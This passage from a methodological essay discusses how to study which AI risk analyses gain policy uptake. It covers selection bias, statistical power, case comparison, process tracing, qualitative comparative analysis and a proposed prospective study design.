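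A fair sample needs a rule for choosing analyses that doesn't depend on whether they were taken up. An investigator could take every paper on AI risk posted to a particular preprint server in 2023, or every report from a fixed list of think tanks, and keep the sample unchanged after learning the outcomes. Lists of funded projects would be better in one respect, because they include work that was never published. The reference lists of influential reports would be a poor source, because they contain only work that someone has already noticed.

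Roughly 100 of the written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance raised some form of losing control of AI. They would make a suitable sample for avoiding survivorship bias, because they all went to the same body for the same purpose and include those that nobody read. Researchers could record their features now and check in a few years which ones show up in UN documents. Most are much shorter than *AI 2027*, though, so the results might not apply to long reports.

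The outcome needs a fixed definition as well. Collier and Mahoney observed in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) that arguments about selection bias sometimes stall because people misunderstand each other about the outcome under study. *AI 2027* counts as a success if the outcome is a senior politician reading it, but so far not if the outcome is a law. The comparison should also allow each analysis the same amount of time after publication to have an effect. Otherwise a paper from 2018 will seem more influential than an equally good one from 2025.

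Researchers should also search equally hard for traces of every analysis, because searching hardest for the influence of famous work will make that work appear the most influential. People have compared the wording of *Frontier AI Regulation* with the executive order because the paper is well known. Nobody has checked whether an obscure paper from the same month also shares a phrase with the order.

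This does not require reading every analysis. In the example of 200 analyses, a researcher could study all 20 successes and a random quarter of the failures, or 45 of them. About 36 of those 45 should have a summary, which multiplied by four gives an estimate of 144 for all the failures. The researcher would then see that summaries were equally common in both groups. The researcher has to choose the failures at random, or close to it. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated case comparisons on a computer and found that some rules for selecting cases identified causes much more reliably than others.

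Comparing successes with failures sometimes confirms what the successes suggest. In DellaVigna and colleagues' study, American cities kept 20 of the messages they tested and dropped 53. Fourteen of the kept messages were new versions of letters the cities already sent, compared with only seven of the dropped ones. This is good evidence that building on an existing routine helps a message get kept. The figure for kept messages alone would prove little, because most of the trials might have involved existing letters.

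### What successes alone can show

When Denrell asked some experts on business "best practices" whether they had also looked at failures, they said no, because they were "interested in success". This is a poor reason to skip the comparison, but studying successes has other uses. Geddes herself thought such studies were ideal for working out the details of how something came about, suggesting possible causes, and finding cases that existing theories can't explain.

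Tracing influence on policy often requires close study of a single case. The shared phrase about "deception and obfuscation" and RAND's part in the drafting suggest a route by which ideas like those in *Frontier AI Regulation* could have reached the executive order. A count of 200 analyses would not have revealed that route. Studying one success closely can also suggest what to measure in a larger sample, such as whether an analysis contains wording that officials could put straight into a rule.

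Successes can also disprove claims that something is necessary. If four of 20 adopted analyses have no summary for officials, then governments don't require one, regardless of the 180 analyses that weren't adopted. Vice President Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, which is about 50 pages, contrary to advisers' frequent claim that senior politicians will not read anything long. One success is enough to disprove such a claim, provided it really is a success. *Frontier AI Regulation* would disprove the claim that an analysis needs conclusive evidence to influence a rule, but only if the drafters of the executive order drew on it.

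## Small samples, chance and better study designs

Even a list of AI risk analyses that includes the failures can mislead if governments and companies adopted only a handful of the analyses. In a small sample, features that have no effect on uptake will often look like its cause.

Suppose an investigator has 12 analyses, six adopted and six ignored, and checks each for 20 yes-or-no features, such as a year in the title or a chart on the first page. None of the features affects uptake, and whether an analysis has a given feature is as random as a coin toss. The investigator will be impressed by any feature that at least five of the six analyses in one group have and at most one of the six in the other group has.

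Suppose an investigator compares six adopted analyses with six ignored ones on 20 features that are unrelated to adoption, and each analysis independently has a 50 percent chance of having each feature. Six coin tosses can come out in 64 ways, seven of which give at least five heads. The chance that at least five adopted analyses have a given feature is therefore 7/64, as is the chance that at most one ignored analysis has it. The chance of both is 1.2 percent, or 2.4 percent if the reverse pattern also counts. If the features are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the 20 shows such a split is 1 − 0.976²⁰, or about 38 percent. With 50 features, it is 70 percent.

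People who write about influential reports seldom list in advance the features they will check. They read the reports and notice what stands out, so nobody can say how many features they considered and rejected.

### How many analyses would be enough?

Suppose that governments adopt 10 percent of analyses without some feature and 20 percent of those with it. Doubling the chance of adoption would matter a great deal to an author. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). The number of analyses needed in each group is roughly:

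n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8] ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent standards. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance in each group, and the last term is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. They would need about 200 analyses with the feature and 200 without it.

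If a feature raises an analysis's chance of adoption from 10% to 20%, researchers comparing only 20 analyses with the feature and 20 without it would expect four adoptions in the first group and two in the second. But in about one such sample in four, the group without the feature would do as well or better, so a helpful feature would look useless or harmful.

About 30 analyses per group would be enough to tell a 10 percent adoption rate from a 40 percent one, but smaller differences between rare outcomes are harder to detect. Telling 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,300 analyses per group. A study of technical AI papers might need samples that large, because policy documents had cited only 0.9 percent of publications in mathematics and computer science.

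### Drawing causes from a few cases

Scholars who compare a few cases often rely on two methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in 1843. Under the method of agreement, if several cases with the same outcome share only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause. Under the method of difference, if two cases differ in only one circumstance and only one of them has the outcome, that circumstance is the cause, or part of it. Advice based on what a few famous reports share uses the method of agreement, usually without naming it.

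Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, argued that these methods work with few cases only under four assumptions, which are seldom realistic in social research. All four are doubtful for AI risk analyses:

- The cause always produces its effect. But a workable proposal may only improve an analysis's chances, in which case one failed proposal proves nothing.
- The researcher has measured everything correctly. But nobody is certain whether *Frontier AI Regulation* influenced President Biden's executive order.
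- The outcome has only one cause. But one analysis might reach officials through a podcast and another through a friend in the White House.
- Causes do not interact. But in Kingdon's theory a proposal matters mainly when a policy window is open.

Ignoring chance can also lead researchers to reject a theory too quickly. In Barbara Geddes's test of Theda Skocpol's theory, only one of eight military defeats led to a revolution, and two revolutions came without a defeat. These results refute the theory if defeat must always lead to revolution or if revolution requires defeat. But Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, points out that defeat may only make revolution more likely. Researchers should then compare the rate of revolution after a defeat with the rate without one, and in Geddes's data this comparison supports Skocpol. Sekhon still agreed with Geddes that Skocpol had chosen her cases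 badly.

The same applies to AI. If governments ignored seven of eight analyses that contained draft legislation, but 49 of every 50 that did not, drafting would still be worthwhile. An author who looked only at the first figure might conclude that it was a waste of time.

### Problems that a larger sample does not solve

Some features of reports nearly always occur together. Reports from large think tanks tend to have a professional summary, a press officer, well-connected authors and a launch event in a capital city. If every report in a sample has all four or none, researchers can't tell which one matters, whatever method they use, and adding more reports of the same kind won't help. They have to look for exceptions, such as a well-connected author who posted a report online without a launch.

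Analyses also influence each other. *AI 2027* used METR's graph of task lengths, and the UN panel relied on the International AI Safety Report, so if governments adopt ideas from all four, those successes are not independent. Suppose a sample contains ten analyses from each of 40 research groups, and analyses from the same group share its style and contacts. If outcomes within a group have a correlation of only 0.1, the sample provides about as much information on the effects of style and contacts as 210 independent analyses would.

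A larger sample also does not remove hindsight bias in coders who know which analyses succeeded, and only makes the resulting false pattern look more certain.

Political changes can also produce a false pattern. The invented figures below compare a quiet year with the year after a major AI incident.

| | Analyses with draft legal text | Analyses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 1 of 20 adopted (5%) | 4 of 80 adopted (5%) |
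| Year after the incident | 20 of 80 adopted (25%) | 5 of 20 adopted (25%) |
| Both years | 21 of 100 adopted (21%) | 9 of 100 adopted (9%) |

Draft text made no difference in either year. It seems to more than double the adoption rate when the two years are combined because authors wrote more of it after the incident, when governments were adopting more analyses of all kinds. A study that combined analyses from before and after the Hugging Face breach could easily make this mistake.

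### The Music Lab experiment

A small lead gained by luck may also grow into a large one, because people often choose what others have already chosen. This process is called cumulative advantage. Finding out how much of a success was due to luck would require running history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

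They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting at zero. They used the choices of the participants who saw no counts to measure each song's quality, meaning how much this audience liked it without knowing what others thought.

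In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among participants who chose independently. The same song did better in some worlds than in others. Better songs did better on average, and the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A second experiment made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

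A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, used a similar online market with 12,207 participants. Some of them saw false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Judging by the Music Lab experiment, the fame of an analysis like *AI 2027* is decent evidence that it was not among the worst of its kind, but weak evidence that it was better than a competent scenario nobody has heard of. If a different newspaper columnist had interviewed a different author in the spring of 2025, the vice president might have read something else. Salganik and colleagues also observe that a market shaped by social influence looks predictable in hindsight, because people seem to agree strongly about what is good.

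Officials pay attention to what their colleagues and the press are reading. Unlike the teenagers choosing free songs in the experiment, they also have advisers and opponents who look for mistakes. Cumulative advantage is therefore likely to matter most early on, when people are first noticing and reading an analysis. It should matter less once lawyers and lobbyists are arguing over a clause, although a proposal has to get that far first. Salganik and colleagues thought social influence was much stronger in real cultural markets than in their experiment, because of marketing, critics and media attention.

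### Predicting which messages spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) asked how well anyone could predict success in advance. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, and tried to predict how many retweets each would get. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the final week.

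They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in success that a model accounts for. An R² of 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average, and an R² of 1 means it is always right. Models that used only a tweet's content, including its subject, the site it linked to and how earlier tweets of the same link had done, had an R² below 0.05. Simple facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. The best model reached 0.48, and the user's past success alone accounted for almost all of that. An author's earlier policy citations may be the nearest equivalent for research.

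To see whether better data would help, Martin and colleagues simulated messages spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users, where they knew everything except the outcomes of chance events. If every message was equally contagious, a perfect forecaster could reach an R² of about 0.93. If contagiousness varied by just 15 percent from message to message, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, apparently because the most contagious messages also spread the most erratically. Small errors in judging a message's quality lowered the maximum further.

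Content may still matter for an AI risk analysis. The models took into account a tweet's topic but not whether it was true or well argued, and an official may spend an hour on a report, much longer than people spend on a tweet. Advice can also be useful even when success is hard to predict. If half of all analyses have a feature that raises their chance of adoption from 10 to 20 percent, that feature accounts for only 2 percent of the variation in outcomes. An author should still want it, but it can't explain why a particular report succeeded.

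Forecasters do much better if they can see how a message does at first. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking". Someone who saw the early traffic to *AI 2027* could have predicted later press coverage fairly well, but that would not have helped anyone write the next scenario.

### Process tracing

When an investigator has only one case, the best option is usually process tracing, which means looking within the case for evidence that would distinguish one explanation from another. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, which differ in how much passing or failing proves. The table applies them to the claim that the drafters of President Biden's executive order took wording from *Frontier AI Regulation*.

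| Test | What it can prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Passing or failing changes the odds a little | The paper and the order both use 10^26 FLOP |
| Hoop | Failing rules the claim out; passing proves little | The drafters could have seen the paper, or a draft of it, before they fixed the wording |
| Smoking gun | Passing confirms the claim; failing weakens it somewhat | An email in which a drafter pastes the phrase from the paper |
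| Doubly decisive | Passing confirms the claim and rules out others; failing rules it out | A complete drafting history that gives the source of each phrase |

The shared phrase about "deception and obfuscation" is stronger evidence than a straw in the wind but isn't quite a smoking gun, because both texts could have copied it from an earlier one. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, notes that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available, and this is also true of White House drafting.

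Collier warned against treating the four categories rigidly, and in a note added in 2019 he recommended Bayesian methods, in which the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. Suppose an investigator starts with a 25 percent belief that the drafters used the paper, and thinks the shared phrase is ten times more likely if they did than if they didn't. The odds that they used it rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77 percent. These inputs are guesses, but writing them down lets critics see exactly what to dispute. Collier also pointed out in the note that competing explanations can both be true. For example, RAND's staff could have supplied the draft text and taken the phrase from the paper.

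Process tracing can make a strong case that one analysis had an effect. It doesn't show how often analyses like it succeed.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two analyses that are alike except for the feature under study. The same group wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, and only the second recommends a policy. But the second also came out more than a year later, when the group was already famous, and in the same month as the Hugging Face breach. If it leads to a law, the recommendation will be only one possible reason. Two reports that one think tank published in the same month, one with draft legislation and one without, would be a much better pair.

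Even good pairs provide less information than their number suggests, because a pair is uninformative if both analyses are adopted or both are ignored. If the two analyses in each pair had adoption rates of 10 and 20 percent, only about eight of 30 pairs would have different outcomes. To meet the usual 5 percent standard, the analysis with the feature would have to be the one adopted in all eight, since chance alone produces a split at least as lopsided as seven to one about 7 percent of the time.

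A think tank could improve on this by tossing a coin to decide which report in each pair includes draft legislation. It would still need many pairs, but reports by better-connected authors would no longer be more likely to include it.

### Qualitative comparative analysis

Uptake may depend on a combination of features, none of which is enough alone. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in the 1980s to find such combinations. In its simplest form, a researcher codes each case as having or lacking each feature and the outcome, then lists every combination of features in a table. The researcher then identifies the combinations that always occur with the outcome and removes any redundant features from them.

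*Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa, 2016) uses an example of 16 rich democracies, seven of them recorded as having generous welfare states. All seven had strong unions and a corporatist system, in which unions and employers negotiate nationally. Each also had strong left-wing parties, a socially and culturally homogeneous population, or both. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) therefore finds two recipes for a generous welfare state.

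The result depends heavily on a few countries. Deleting Ireland removes the recipe that relies on homogeneity, because Ireland is the only country that has every ingredient except strong left-wing parties. Deleting Belgium removes the other recipe, because only Belgium has every ingredient except homogeneity. The result is even more sensitive to errors in coding the outcome. If the method accepts only combinations whose cases all have the same outcome, there are nine countries among the 16 where a wrong outcome for that country alone changes the result.

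Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, had used this example to test the method by deleting each country and each pair of countries in turn, and then reversing their outcomes. He concluded that people who use QCA to search for patterns and ignore errors in their data can reach dramatically misleading conclusions. Thiem and colleagues found that Hug had mistyped the outcomes for Germany and the Netherlands. They also objected that tests like his count any change as a failure, even when the new result is compatible with the old one, as when one of two recipes is lost and the other remains.

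QCA also has no built-in way to estimate how likely its patterns are to be due to chance, although it implicitly tests many hypotheses at once, as Braumoeller (2015) points out in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*. *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016) cites a warning by Lieberson that the method would often find patterns in random data. Some versions code features by degree instead of yes or no, but Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015), in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, found that minor changes to the settings could change their results.

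Four yes-or-no features give 16 possible combinations. If 12 AI risk analyses were assigned features at random, about half would be the only one with their combination, and QCA would treat the combination as a recipe for success whenever that one analysis was adopted. *Frontier AI Regulation* might well be the only analysis with its combination, so a recipe could appear or disappear depending on whether the researcher counts it as adopted.

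Qualitative comparative analysis is more useful for testing a combination of conditions specified in advance. Kingdon's theory provides one, since it predicts action when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. A researcher could write rules for coding all three conditions, apply them to a new set of AI risk analyses, and repeat the test with each doubtful case coded the other way.

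### Blind coding

Coders already know what happened to *AI 2027*, so they can't score it blind, but they could do so for the hundreds of analyses they have never heard of. Someone else would first remove the names of authors and organizations, and two coders would then score each text separately, using written rules. For example, they might mark a proposal as workable only if it specifies who should act and under what legal power. Large disagreements between coders would show that the rules need work. Schiff's study of federal AI documents had no such check.

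Researchers could measure hindsight bias directly by telling half the coders which analyses succeeded and comparing their scores with those of the other half. They could use a language model to do the coding cheaply, but if the model was trained after an analysis became famous, its training data may include information about that success.

### Forecasts registered before publication

Hindsight can't bias forecasts made before publication. Before the AI Futures Project publishes its next scenario, for example, several people could read a draft and each estimate the probability that an official American or British document will cite it within two years. They would deposit their forecasts with a registry that records the date and prevents changes.

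Forecasts would also show whether experts know as much as they think. For example, the people DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed greatly underestimated how much an existing routine would help cities keep using a message they had tested.

One forecast, however, is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If governments adopt 10 percent of analyses, someone who always forecasts a 10 percent chance will average 0.09. A much better forecaster, who correctly sorts the analyses into equal groups with 5 and 15 percent chances of adoption, will average 0.0875. Telling the two forecasters apart by their scores would take a great many forecasts.

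The registry should also keep forecasts sealed until the period ends. If it announced that experts expected a report to be influential, officials might read the report for that reason, much as songs in the Music Lab became more popular after listeners saw falsely high download counts.

### A feasible study

A research group could combine several of these methods in a study of analyses published in 2027. The group would first register its whole plan, including the rules for choosing, coding and judging the analyses.

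The group would list all English-language reports and papers of at least ten pages, from a fixed set of publishers and one preprint server, that warn of serious harm from advanced AI and address governments or companies. It would then choose 600 at random, with no more than five from any organization, and continue into 2028 if too few qualified. Because the study would test five theories, it should hold each to a stricter standard, say a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. At that standard, telling a 10 percent uptake rate from a 20 percent one takes about 300 analyses per group, or 600 for two groups.

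Two blind coders would score every text. At 90 minutes per text, this would take 1,800 hours in total, about a year's work for one person. For each analysis, they would also record a distinctive phrase that no official document had yet used and write a paraphrase of it for comparison.

The group would choose half of the 600 analyses at random and ask an organization that officials already trust to brief them on those. To avoid overloading officials, each would hear about only one analysis a month.

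The main outcome would be whether, within two years of publication, an official document or company safety policy cited the analysis or an official raised it in a hearing or debate. Researchers would spend the same amount of time searching for uses of each analysis, without knowing its score or whether it had been in the briefings. They would record rule changes separately, since there would probably be too few to compare.

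The group would compare uptake rates among analyses published in the same three months, so that a change in politics could not produce a false pattern. It would also trace how each apparent change to a rule came about.

| Theory | Main comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's multiple streams | Analyses with and without a workable proposal | Proposals don't help, or help just as much where no policy window is open |
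| Weiss's enlightenment model | Official use of the distinctive phrases and of their paraphrases | The phrases appear no more often than the paraphrases |
| Boundary organizations | Analyses with and without a briefing | Briefings make no difference |
| Cumulative advantage | New uptake in the second year, with and without a briefing | Briefings help in the first year, but the advantage disappears in the second |
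| Lists of features of influential reports | Analyses with high and low scores on a published list | High scorers do no better |

No single result would settle the matter. A study with 80 percent power misses a real effect of the expected size one time in five, and a phrase that seems to come from an analysis can come from an earlier source that nobody checked. The group would also need a pilot study of older analyses to estimate the base rate. If uptake were closer to 2 percent than 10 percent, distinguishing 2 percent from 4 percent would take about 1,700 analyses in each arm of the study, and the group would have to choose a more common outcome, such as whether officials had read the analysis.

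Kingdon's theory would be the hardest to test, because even a sample of six hundred analyses would cover only one policy window if only one opened in Washington during the study. American state legislatures would provide more windows, because they face different incidents and elections and many consider AI bills every year. The group could define an open window in advance, for example as a month when a legislature holds at least two hearings on AI, and compare uptake across the 50 states. However, the states would not be 50 independent cases, because they copy each other's bills.
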